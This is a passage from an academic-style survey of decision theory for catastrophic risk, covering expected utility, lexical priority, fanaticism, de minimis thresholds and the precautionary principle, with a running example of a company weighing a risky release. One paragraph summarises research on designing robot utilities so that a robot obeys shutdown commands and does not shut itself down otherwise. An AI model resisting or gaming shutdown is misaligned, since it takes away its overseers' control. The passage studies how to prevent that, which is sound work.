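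Her main argument is mathematical. She describes an act by its outcome in each possible state of the world, such as each average temperature the planet might reach. A ranking is insensitive to small-probability events if, whenever one act ranks above another, there is some probability low enough that changing the outcomes in any set of states with a lower combined probability can't reverse the order. She proves that expected utility theory is insensitive to such events.

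To prove this, suppose one act's expected utility is δ higher than another's, and all utilities lie between −K and K. Changing an act's outcomes in states with a total probability of ε changes its expected utility by at most 2Kε. If ε is δ/(6K), neither act's expected utility changes by more than δ/3, so the first act's is still higher. For Release and Hold, δ is 4.99, so if K is 5,000, ε is about 1 in 6,000.

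This result is much weaker than the word "insensitive" suggests. The figure of 1 in 6,000 applies only to this pair of acts, so it doesn't show that expected utility theory ignores every danger less likely than that. The figure would be lower if the two acts were closer in value or if worse outcomes were possible. The result also depends on the limit K, because without a limit on how bad an outcome can be, a bad enough catastrophe could reverse the ranking at any probability. Chichilnisky points out that theorists usually assume such a limit to avoid the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has infinite expected utility.

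She also assumes that probabilities are countably additive: if no two events in an infinite sequence can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. So if a catastrophe is confined to more and more remote states, its probability must shrink towards zero, and so must its weight in the expected utility formula.

Her own three axioms are these:

1. The value of an act depends on its utilities in a linear and continuous way, so that small changes in utility make only small changes in value.
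2. The ranking must not be insensitive to events of small probability.
3. The ranking must not be insensitive to events of large probability.

Expected utility satisfies the first and third but not the second. (Chichilnisky writes that it fails the third as well, but a change to very probable events can obviously reverse an expected utility ranking.) Her theorem is that any ranking which satisfies all three must have the form

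$$W(x) = \lambda \int u(x(s))\,d\mu(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\varphi(u(x))$$

where x(s) is the outcome of act x in state s, μ is the ordinary probability and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term is expected utility. The second, φ, gives no weight to any bounded range of states and puts all its weight on what happens beyond every such range. If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever, φ can be the utility that the act settles down to as the numbers rise.

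Suppose Release goes wrong for the company in every state numbered above some cutoff, and that those states have a total probability of 0.001. With λ at 0.99, Release is worth 0.99 × 4.99 − 0.01 × 5,000, or about −45, so the company holds. Even as the probability of catastrophe approaches zero, the value of Release rises only to about −40. But if the gain were above about 50.5, the company would accept a small enough chance of catastrophe. It would make exactly the same choices under Buchak's rule with the risk function 0.99p, which jumps at certainty.

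Chichilnisky's criterion adds its two terms, so a large enough gain in the first makes up for a loss in the second. It therefore allows catastrophe to be traded against ordinary gains. It violates a different kind of continuity, on which the weight of a danger approaches zero as its probability does. The table compares the three rules with expected utility, using the same arrangement of states.

| Gain from success | Chance of catastrophe | Expected utility | Lowest chance first | Cap of 1 in 10,000 | Two-part criterion, λ = 0.99 |
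|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | Release | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 10 | 0.00009 | Release | Hold | Release | Hold |
| 60 | 0.001 | Release | Hold | Hold | Release |

The result depends heavily on how the states are arranged. Suppose the same catastrophe, with the same 0.001 probability, happens only in state 7. The catastrophe then doesn't affect the second term, and Release is worth about 5.04, slightly more than its expected utility. The company could get either answer by describing the catastrophe as a single state or as an endless series of slightly different ones, which is a serious fault in a theory meant to guide decisions about catastrophe.

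Chichilnisky's practical example doesn't need her new theory. She imagines an electricity company that wants to maximise expected output and minimise the probability of a blackout. If it combines these aims by subtracting from expected output a penalty proportional to the probability of a blackout, it is maximising the expected value of output minus a fixed penalty for each blackout. This is ordinary expected utility, which she proves violates her second axiom.

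Asteroids show how much depends on the choice of λ. An asteroid big enough to cause a mass extinction hits the earth roughly once in 100 million years. Suppose it would destroy $120 trillion of output a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5%, the loss would be worth $2,400 trillion at impact, but the expected loss over all future years is worth about $480 million today. If the second term has a weight of 1 in 100,000 and counts the full $2,400 trillion, it adds $24 billion, which is 50 times the expected loss. With a weight of one half, it adds $1,200 trillion, or ten years of the world's output. The axioms don't determine which weight to use. The second term would also be just as large if such asteroids hit once in 100 billion years.

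The economist Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, is more concerned about losing countable additivity, a property that probability theorists have long relied on. For example, it lets them find the probability of a range of temperatures by adding up the probabilities within it. He conjectures that a different theory could deal with rare events and catastrophes while keeping this property.

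Hammond's theory would use infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. It would compare acts first by their expected utility at ordinary probabilities, and consider infinitesimal ones only to break ties. This gives catastrophes with infinitesimal probability the lowest priority. If Release had an infinitesimal chance of catastrophe, it would still beat Hold by 10 to 0 at the first step, and the catastrophe would never be considered. The theory explains how an event with no ordinary probability can matter, but it doesn't support putting catastrophe first.

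Hammond's other suggestion is more useful to them. Building on work by Jacques Drèze and Michael Jones-Lee on the value of life, he describes a critical probability of catastrophe, above which no compensation is enough for any further increase. Expected utility theory allows this if there is a limit to how much good money can do. Suppose no success, however profitable, could be worth more than 60 to the company. It should then refuse any chance of catastrophe above about 1.2%, whatever anyone offers. This limit needs no separate rule and produces no sudden jump, but it is far less strict than most people who reject continuity would want.

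### Making lexical priority workable

Smith looks for a workable version of lexical priority. He argues only that decision theory can represent such priority, not that anything has it. His standard example is the view that we should never take an innocent life to prevent mild headaches, no matter how many.

One way to represent this is to make a death infinitely bad. Smith objects with the example of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but their chances of killing the patient are 1 in 5, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three medicines have the same expected utility, and a doctor who maximizes expected utility may choose any of them.

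Smith's first change is to give each outcome two utilities, one for deaths and one for headaches, and to compare the headache utilities only if the death utilities are equal. The third medicine then ranks best. But a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, so this version still forbids the drive, no matter how many headaches it would cure. The company had the same problem with its staff lunches.

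According to Smith, Chad Lee-Stronach proposed solving the problem in 2018 by ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Smith builds a similar threshold into the rule itself. If the threshold is 1 in 5 million, the driver can ignore the chance of a fatal crash, and the headache counts again.

If the company uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a chance of catastrophe just above it overrides every possible gain, while a chance just below it is ignored. This is more abrupt than the cap, which kept the catastrophe in the expected utility calculation.

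Smith's next example shows that the threshold also depends on how we describe the outcomes. In a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If we count taking any poisoned pill as one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold of 1 in 5 million, so we can't ignore it. If we count each poisoned pill separately, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and we can ignore them all. If we count every pill in the pile separately, every outcome falls below the threshold, so we have no outcomes left to compare.

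Lee-Stronach avoids that last result by ignoring an outcome only if it is unlikely compared with the most likely one, so at least one outcome always remains. But Smith proves that, under fairly general assumptions, dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

Smith therefore proposes a different measure, normic risk, for deciding which outcomes we may ignore. An outcome has low normic risk if it would be abnormal, meaning it would need a lot of explaining. A fatal crash on a short drive has low normic risk, because the driver would have to have lost consciousness or the brakes would have to have failed. Taking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not be abnormal. Dividing this outcome into one for each poisoned pill doesn't let us ignore it, since drawing one particular poisoned pill needs no more explanation than drawing any other. We still use probabilities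 to average over the outcomes that remain. He proves that once the outcomes are described finely enough, describing them more finely doesn't change the verdict.

This gives Smith's objection to the $10 argument a formal basis, but the results are strict. If one pill in a billion is poisoned and we pick at random, we aren't allowed to give one to a friend with a headache. The measure can also be too lenient, because an outcome can be quite probable and still abnormal, which Smith finds troubling. He suggests a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high, and stresses that his rule permits but doesn't require people to ignore abnormal outcomes.

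On Smith's approach, a 0.001 probability of catastrophe isn't enough to determine what the company should do. If one in every thousand devices of this kind has a hidden flaw that nobody can detect, a catastrophe would need no special explanation, so avoiding it takes priority and the company must hold. But if a catastrophe would happen only if several well-tested safeguards failed together, it would need a great deal of explaining, so the company may be allowed to ignore it and release, even at the same probability. Many people would probably feel some difference between these cases, though the public would be in equal danger in both. It is also hard to say what would be abnormal for a technology that nobody has used before.

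Lexical priority is easier to apply when the first consideration doesn't depend on chance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies it to a robot that should shut down when a person tells it to, shouldn't shut itself down otherwise, and should do its tasks well. A utility is non-Archimedean if some differences in value are greater than any finite multiple of others, as with the two-part utilities in Smith's example.

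They assume that a person's preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and that her preferences about tasks don't depend on shutdown. They then prove that the robot can meet both shutdown requirements for every task if and only if the value of shutting down depends on what the person has told it to do. An ordinary utility function can achieve this by including a bonus for obedience larger than any difference in value between tasks. They also prove that a lexical utility function, which ranks obedience first and the task second, represents the same preferences.

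For a fixed number of tasks, the robot doesn't strictly need a non-Archimedean utility. Benavoli and his co-authors prefer one because an ordinary bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to tell a good way of doing a task from a bad one.

Their result is about obeying an instruction rather than avoiding catastrophe. They acknowledge that a strict rule against killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch a coffee, because every drive has some chance of killing someone. Shutdown avoids this difficulty in their model because the robot either obeys or doesn't. But if the robot had to minimise the chance of ever failing to obey, it might spend all its time testing its off switch instead of fetching coffee.

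## Very small chances, ignored or added up

A company that always put reducing its chance of catastrophe first would have to give up its staff lunches to fund one more safety test. One way to avoid this is to give very small chances less weight than expected utility theory does, or no weight at all. The theory already weights each outcome in proportion to its probability, so anyone who wants a further discount has to explain why that weighting is wrong. The usual explanation is that it gives absurd results when an enormous stake has a tiny probability.

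### A chain of gambles

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Each further swap he offers multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Ticket | Years of happy life | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
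| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| n | 10ⁿ | 0.999ⁿ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each ticket seems better than the one before. But if she makes all 50,000 swaps, she has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such gambles must have at least one of three features:

1. Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
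2. Recklessness: however good a sure thing is, and however small a probability, a large enough prize with that probability is better.
3. Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, we can follow any ticket with a better one that is slightly less likely to win, and repeat this until the chance of winning is as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

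The same chain works for losses. Ticket 0 is one year of suffering for certain, ticket 1 is a 0.999 probability of 10 years, and so on. Each ticket seems worse than the one before. A reckless theory implies that someone should accept any finite period of suffering for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a long enough one. A timid theory implies that, somewhere in the chain, a slight cut in the probability makes up for any increase in the suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to believe about losses than about gains, since each further year of suffering seems no less bad than the last.

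Expected utility theory is reckless about losses if there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be, and timid if there is a limit. Buchak's rule doesn't change this. Her risk function can shrink or enlarge the weight on a small chance, but if the weight is above zero, a bad enough outcome will still outweigh everything else.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be stops the chain early. If the losses were deaths, the devil would run out of living people after nine swaps, with the probability still at 0.99. Even the 10⁵² future lives that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested an interstellar civilisation could support would run out after 52 swaps, with the probability at about 0.95. So someone who agrees with Broome that the possible harm is finite never reaches the later tickets. That person's theory is timid, but only because no larger loss exists to offset the drop in probability.

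If the limit applies to the badness of suffering rather than its amount, the results are stranger. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of suffering is already close to as bad as anything can be. Then, to reverse an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a person should agree to suffer for 10⁸⁰ years instead of 10¹⁰ if a coin lands heads, in return for one extra second of happiness if it lands tails. The badness of a new disaster would also depend on what had happened elsewhere. If enough terrible things had happened in distant galaxies to bring the total near the limit, a disaster on earth would hardly matter.

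Recklessness has strange results too. It implies that for any loss there is a second so bad that a 1/2 chance of it is worse than the first for certain, a third so bad that a 1/4 chance of it is worse than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second loss, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on for ever would be worse than every one of its possible results, so a person who faced it would be relieved whatever happened. Recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinitely bad outcome is worse than any finite loss, so a reckless company would worry only about such outcomes.

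Wilkinson (2022, *In defence of fanaticism*) accepts recklessness anyway. Theories that avoid it can make our choices depend on remote events we can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson calls fanaticism "highly plausible" compared with such implications.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In climate economics, the problem appeared in a model meant to guide policy. Weitzman based his concern about humanity's collapse on what he called the dismal theorem, published in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The theorem assumes that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

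In a simplified example, the utility of consumption C is −1/C, so the badness doubles whenever consumption halves, and the probability of consumption halving n times is proportional to 1/n⁴. Ten halvings contribute 1,024/10,000, or about 0.1, to the expected loss. Twenty contribute 6.6 and thirty contribute 1,326. The contributions keep growing, so the expected loss is infinite, and almost all of it comes from outcomes that will almost certainly not happen. If the probability instead fell to a quarter of its previous value with each halving, each contribution would be half the one before and the total would be finite.

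Weitzman derived the fat tail from uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, we have to estimate its spread from limited data. When we average over all the spreads that the data allow, we get a curve with a much thicker tail, and no finite amount of data makes the tail thin enough for the expected loss to be finite. Strictly, his theorem concerns the present value of one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future. In the example, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves, so its expected value is infinite too. Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change may depend mostly on how the analyst treats the extreme tail, not that we should give up everything we have to pass on one more unit.

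The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly, but argued that the theorem's conditions are too special to apply to most uncertain dangers. The infinity disappears if the distribution has a thinner tail or utility has a lower bound. He particularly objected to the assumption about utility, because it implies that a society would pay any amount to remove an infinitesimal chance of zero consumption.

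A floor makes the expected loss finite, but the size of that loss depends on where the floor is. If utility in the example stops falling after 20 halvings, the expected loss is about 61. If it stops after 30, the loss is about 15,800, or 260 times as much. Nordhaus has the stronger argument here, although this sensitivity seems to support Weitzman. Twenty halvings leave people with a millionth of what they consume now and 30 leave them with a billionth, and nobody could survive on either. A utility function that makes the second outcome a thousand times worse therefore isn't describing anything that people could care about. The badness of extinction still has to be estimated, and a formula for consumption is a poor basis for the estimate.

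### Small chances traded for sure gains

A limit on harm deals with the devil's later tickets, but it doesn't justify ignoring small chances in general. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that we seldom choose between a sure thing and a tiny chance. For example, humanity has some chance of extinction whatever we do, and a safety project would change that chance slightly. Someone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities needs a principle that also covers small changes in probability.

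Tarsney's version requires that, for some sure improvement and some small probability, we always prefer the improvement to moving that much probability from a much worse outcome to a much better one, whatever the two outcomes are. He calls this general anti-fanaticism and proves that it conflicts with three weak premises:

- Acyclicity: preferences don't run in a circle.
- Minimal dominance: if one outcome is better than another, we should prefer having it for certain to having the other for certain.
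- No best outcome: any outcome could be at least slightly better.

A parallel proof for losses replaces the last premise with the claim that any outcome could be slightly worse.

To see how the proof works, suppose someone always prefers one sure unit of improvement to a shift of 0.001 in probability. She holds a bet on a wheel with 1,000 equally likely numbers, which pays 1,001 units on every number. A trader offers to add 1 unit to every number if she gives up 1,001 units on number 1. She accepts, because the gain is certain and the loss has a probability of only 0.001. The trader then offers the same deal for each of the other numbers in turn, and she accepts every time. After 1,000 deals, every number has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so the wheel pays 1,000 whatever comes up. She preferred each new bet to the one before, but she must also prefer her original sure 1,001 to the sure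 1,000 she has now, so her preferences form a cycle.

The argument doesn't need unlimited stakes, so it still applies to a finite species on a finite planet. Someone who follows expected utility theory avoids the circle by refusing the first deal, because each deal has an average gain of 1 unit and an average loss of 1.001. Over a thousand deals, the net losses of 0.001 add up to the missing unit.

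Tarsney prefers to allow incomplete preferences rather than conclude that we must be fanatics. A person may then have no preference between a sure gain and a small shift in probability until her own past choices commit her. She could consistently accept 999 deals and refuse the last, but this would leave her with a 999 in 1,000 chance of getting 999 units, two fewer than she started with. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) again defends an intermediate view, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

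Barrett (2024, *In Defence of Moderation*) is more willing to ignore small probabilities. He replies to the devil's chain that the line between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a few grains aren't a heap. Similarly, no single swap seems to make the probability negligible, yet 1 in 10²¹ is negligible. So he accepts that a large enough gain makes up for a slight drop in probability, but only while the probability remains non-negligible.

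Barrett considers two ways of ignoring small chances. Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulated but don't endorse, sets aside the best and worst results of each act, up to some total probability, and uses them only to break ties. Barrett leans towards ignoring small probabilities of making a large difference. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the world already has a 0.05 chance of catastrophe, which Release would raise to 0.051. Tail discounting counts the extra 0.001, because the total is well above the threshold. On Barrett's preferred view, the company compares its act with what would have happened anyway, finds a difference of only 0.001, and ignores it.

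Barrett shows how ignoring small chances can lose a person money. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and a woman is certain to receive $1,000,000. She will pay a small fee for a deal that adds $50 and lowers her chance of the million to 0.95, and another fee for a deal that adds $50 more and lowers it to 0.90. Her original position now offers a 0.10 higher chance of the million, which is too much to ignore, so she pays a third fee to return to it. She ends up with what she had at the start, minus three fees.

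Barrett replies that reckless theories do worse, since they can lead a person to pay any finite sum to recover a gamble she has just given up. That is a fair answer to the fanatic, but not to someone who maximises expected utility with a limit on utility, because such limits can avoid these losses, as Barrett acknowledges. The woman can also buy her million back, whereas a company that has raised the chance of catastrophe in many small steps may have no way to lower it again.

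### De minimis thresholds

Regulators' version of the proposal is the de minimis threshold, a probability below which a decision-maker ignores a risk or treats it as negligible. American agencies, for example, have often used a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer. If 330 million people each faced exactly that chance, about 330 of them would get cancer. Tarsney notes that writers on de minimis risk mostly treat such thresholds as rules of thumb for policymakers, not as basic principles of rationality.

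There is little agreement about where to set the threshold. Barrett mentions Buffon's proposal of 1 in 10,000 (1777), Condorcet's of 1 in 144,768 (1785) and Bradley Monton's of 1 in two quadrillion (2019). The 0.001 chance in Release is above all of them. Ignoring a chance below the threshold changes the decision only if the catastrophe is bad enough for that chance to matter. A chance of 9 in 100,000, for example, falls below Buffon's threshold, but expected utility already favours Release at that level, so ignoring the chance wouldn't change the company's choice. If the catastrophe were a hundred times as bad, at −500,000, the same chance would give Release an expected utility of about −35. Expected utility theory would then favour holding, while Buffon's threshold would still favour release.

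In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Adler argues that a fully rational policymaker would not need such thresholds. She could give every small risk its proper weight, and a risk with negligible weight would not change her choice. Only the limits on a real policymaker's time and reasoning ability could justify ignoring small risks. Even then, Adler thinks it is unclear which thresholds are justified or how we could find out.

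If we ignore chances below a threshold to save effort, a low probability isn't enough to justify ignoring one. A 1 in 10 million chance of a bruise isn't worth a week of analysis, but the same chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, which is enough that most governments would spend a week on it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson, in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), argue that thresholds can't do even this more modest job. They pose a dilemma about whether to add risks together before comparing them with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a policy is certain to kill exactly one of ten million people, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of dying is one in ten million. A regulator who looks at each person separately ignores every one of these risks, and so ignores a certain death. If she adds the risks first, she gets the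 right answer, but she has to identify and estimate every small risk before she may ignore any. People with limited time and information can't do that, and on Adler's argument only they have a reason to use a threshold.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024), Smith replaces probability with his measure of abnormality to defend ignoring small risks. An outcome that could happen in several ways is as abnormal as the least abnormal of those ways, so a regulator doesn't have to add anything up. She also can't ignore the certain death, because a death needs no special explanation once the policy is in place.

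The drawback is that abnormal risks never add up to a normal one, even when they should. If a fatal crash on one short drive would be abnormal, so would at least one fatal crash in ten million short drives. With a 1 in 10 million chance on each drive, a transport ministry that ignored abnormal risks would ignore a 63% chance of at least one fatal crash.

### What repetition does

Tarsney credits Lundgren and Stefánsson with a related argument, that someone who always ignores small chances of catastrophe may make catastrophe nearly inevitable in the long run. If each act has an independent chance p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in n acts is

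$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each act independently has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% over 100 acts and 63% over 1,000. By contrast, repeating a coin flip between $10 and nothing makes a bad result less likely. A single flip has a 50% chance of beating a sure $4. Over 100 flips, the chance of beating 100 sure payments of $4 is 97%, because that takes only 41 heads.

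| Repetitions | Chance of at least one catastrophe at 0.001 each | Chance that the flips beat the sure payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 62% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 63% | above 99.99% |

The figures for catastrophe assume that the chances are independent. But the 0.001 might be the company's degree of belief that its basic design has a flaw that is bound to cause a catastrophe at the first release. In that case, 1,000 releases of that design are no more dangerous than one, because if the first goes well, the flaw isn't there. The chances accumulate only if each release brings a new danger.

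A single rule can produce both of these opposite trends if we apply it to the whole series, so the trends don't by themselves show that ordinary gambles and catastrophes need different principles. Suppose a person follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. If she must decide about several flips at once, she refuses seven, just as she refused one, but accepts eight. A hundred flips are worth about $472 to her, against $400 for the sure payments. Thoma and Weisberg's whole-life gambles had a similar effect, since a person who is cautious about a single bet may accept it as part of a larger one.

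The effect of repeating a release depends on whether the company can carry on after a disaster. Suppose first that each disaster costs 5,000 units but leaves later releases unaffected. On Buchak's rule, one release is worth −0.015, but a series of 100 is worth about 43.5, so the company should accept the series. If instead the first disaster ends the series, the 100 releases are worth about −1.4, and adding more never makes the value positive, because the company doesn't survive to collect the gains that could make up for the disaster.

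| 100 releases, compared with 0 for holding every time | Expected utility | Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| The company can carry on after a disaster | 499 | 43.5 |
| The first disaster ends the series | 475 | −1.4 |

Expected utility theory also takes lost future gains into account, though the effect is less dramatic. If the −5,000 doesn't already include the gains that later releases would have brought, a catastrophe destroys those too. With 999 further releases to come, the first is worth only about 1.8 units more than skipping it, compared with 4.99 for a release with nothing after it. The theory still recommends all 1,000, despite the 63% chance of catastrophe. Someone who finds that unacceptable disagrees with expected utility theory or with the figure of −5,000, and evaluating the whole series doesn't remove that disagreement.

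### Choosing one at a time

Someone who evaluates a series of bets as a whole still has to carry it out one bet at a time. In *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. If the colleague would refuse the single bet whatever he had already won or lost, he would refuse the hundredth. Knowing that, he should treat the ninety-ninth as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Samuelson concluded that, under this condition, someone who maximises expected utility must refuse the whole series.

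Buchak's rule lets a person accept the series as a package, but the same reasoning leads her to refuse every flip if she can stop at any time. With one flip left, she prefers the sure $4 whatever she has already won. With two left, she knows she will take the $4 next time, so she again compares one flip with $4 and takes the $4. The same holds for every earlier flip, so she ends up with $400, although she values the package at $472. She needs some way to commit herself, such as a contract for all hundred flips.

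With catastrophe, choosing one act at a time has the opposite danger. If the company may ignore any chance up to 0.001, it can make a thousand releases that each carry that chance, ignore the danger every time, and run a 63% chance of catastrophe overall. A limit on the total chance would prevent this. To keep the total over 1,000 releases below 1 in 10,000, the company would have to keep the chance from each release below about 1 in 10 million. The earlier cap of 1 in 10,000 on each release would allow a total of 9.5%.

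Repetition is therefore a good reason not to ignore small chances one by one, but a weak reason to adopt a separate principle for catastrophe. A rule for whole series already treats recoverable and irreversible losses differently, because people can go on to benefit from the average only if their losses are recoverable. Applying the rule requires identifying which outcomes end the series, but not which count as catastrophic.

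A rule that adds up small chances must specify which acts belong to the series. A hundred companies that each make ten releases create the same danger as one company that makes a thousand, a 63% chance of catastrophe. But each company's own releases carry only a 1% chance, so if every company evaluates only its own series, they can all stay within a 1% limit. The people exposed to all thousand releases have the best reason to add up the chances, but none of them decides whether to release.

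## Precautionary rules when probabilities are unknown

Whether the company averages its chances of catastrophe, caps them or adds them up, it has to start from a probability, such as 0.001. For a technology that nobody has used before, it may have no good reason to choose that figure over one ten times higher or lower. This may be the real difficulty with applying expected utility theory to catastrophes. People may distrust the answer because they distrust the probabilities behind it, rather than because the outcomes are so bad.

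### How much the decision-maker knows

Stefánsson sorts catastrophic risks by what we know about their probability. Astronomers can confidently calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the earth, so expected utility theory should apply. For climate change, he thinks we can only compare the probability of catastrophe with other probabilities. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of catastrophic social and economic consequences at 10% or more. On that estimate, we know that such a catastrophe is at least as likely as drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of ten balls, but not how much more likely.

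With other dangers, we know only that a catastrophe is possible. Stefánsson's example is the threat that artificial intelligence poses to humanity's existence. Experts often guess at its probability, but he thinks they would readily admit that they are guessing.

A person may also suspect that her act could have some important result she hasn't thought of. Decision theorists call this conscious unawareness, and Stefánsson finds no consensus on how someone in that position should choose. If she doesn't suspect that she is missing something, it makes little sense to ask how she should respond to her unawareness, though we can still ask whether she ought to have suspected it.

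None of these levels depends on how bad the outcome is. A person can know the exact chance of a catastrophe and have no idea of the odds of a $10 bet. If a special rule is needed because probabilities are unknown, it should apply to the bet, and expected utility theory should apply to the catastrophe.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

A company that can't settle on one probability may still rule some out. Suppose its evidence is compatible with any chance of catastrophe from 0.0001 to 0.002. If the chance is p, the expected utility of Release is 10 − 5,010p, which ranges from about 9.5 at the lowest chance to −0.02 at the highest. The expected utility of Hold is still 0.

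The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. It values each act at the lowest expected utility the act might have:

$$V(A) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} EU_P(A)$$

Here 𝒫 is the set of probability functions that the company hasn't ruled out. Release is worth −0.02 on this rule, so the company holds.

Stefánsson thinks the rule is arguably too cautious. A variant takes account of the highest expected utility as well, with a weight α between 0 and 1 that reflects the decision-maker's optimism:

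$$V(A) = \alpha \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} EU_P(A) + (1-\alpha) \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} EU_P(A)$$

Someone who is aware of a possible catastrophe but can't even compare probabilities can again use maximin. This rule ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so the company holds off no matter how large the gain from success might be.

If the set contains a single probability function, maxmin expected utility and its variant reduce to ordinary expected utility. If the company can't rule out any chance of catastrophe from 0 to 1, the lowest expected utility of Release is −5,000, and maxmin expected utility gives the same answer as maximin.

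| Range for the chance of catastrophe | Highest expected utility of Release | Lowest expected utility of Release | Choice under maxmin expected utility | Weight α above which the variant favours Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.0019 | 9.5 | 0.48 | Release | any weight will do |
| 0.0001 to 0.002 | 9.5 | −0.02 | Hold | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 9.5 | −40.1 | Hold | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 to 1 | 9.5 | −5,000 | Hold | 0.998 |

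The company's maxmin choice depends only on the top of its probability range, and lowering that from 0.002 to 0.0019 reverses the choice. If the company asks a hundred experts and includes every estimate, one pessimist can determine the choice even if the other 99 think the technology is ten times safer. The company could leave out estimates that seem unreasonable, but it would then have to judge which probabilities are reasonable, which is not obviously easier than choosing a single one.

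The rule also does not always favour holding. Suppose Release would prevent a pandemic as bad as the catastrophe, and the chance of this pandemic if the company holds is between 0 and 0.01. The lowest expected utility of Hold is then −50, so the company releases. Unknown probabilities count against whichever act has the worse possibilities, which can be the act that looks cautious.

The same rule applies to small bets. Suppose a coin pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and its chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. The bet's lowest expected utility is 3, so the company takes a sure 4 instead, though it would prefer the bet if it knew the coin was fair. But the company would choose Release if it knew that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 0.001, so someone who still objects to Release in that case can't be objecting to ignorance of the probability.

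### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle applies only when there is a threat of grave harm and scientific uncertainty about it. In the best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see this as more than a truism, because no reasonable rule would require full certainty before taking measures that are worth their cost. The risk researcher Terje Aven has a stronger version that doesn't mention cost. In his version, if an activity could have serious consequences and these are scientifically uncertain, we should take precautions or not carry it out.

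Boyer-Kassem (2017) explains in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that people use the precautionary principle for different purposes. Some treat it as a decision rule for choosing one act over another. Others treat it as a constraint on how institutions make decisions, or as a guide to what we should believe. It competes with expected utility theory only as a decision rule, and the proofs against it apply only to that use.

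We don't need a formal proof to see that an extreme version of the precautionary principle fails. *Precautions & nature* describes a principle that tells us to avoid creating any risk of harm until we have established safety, and argues that such strong forms are incoherent. Boyer-Kassem reports a common argument for this, which is that precautions can also do harm, so the principle would forbid them too. It would forbid the company both to release its technology and to let the pandemic spread. Most defenders therefore accept that some dangers, or some differences between dangers, are small enough to overlook. They also accept some trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary goods. The main proofs are about whether they can consistently do both.

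### Peterson's proofs

Peterson defined a catastrophe as an outcome whose utility falls below a threshold. In 2002 he proposed conditions that a catastrophe-averse decision rule should meet, and found that no rule could meet them all. He concluded that we should give up "rigid" catastrophe aversion, which for him included maximin and some versions of the precautionary principle, and he considered a less rigid kind.

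Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two further theorems. One concerns a version of the principle under which the act less likely to have a "fatal" (catastrophic) outcome is always better, and two acts equally likely to have one are equally good. Suppose two acts each have a 0.001 chance of catastrophe. The first has a 0.0009 chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 chance of killing a billion, and the second reverses these chances. This version of the principle ranks the acts as equal. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, making a worse outcome less likely is better, so the first act must be better.

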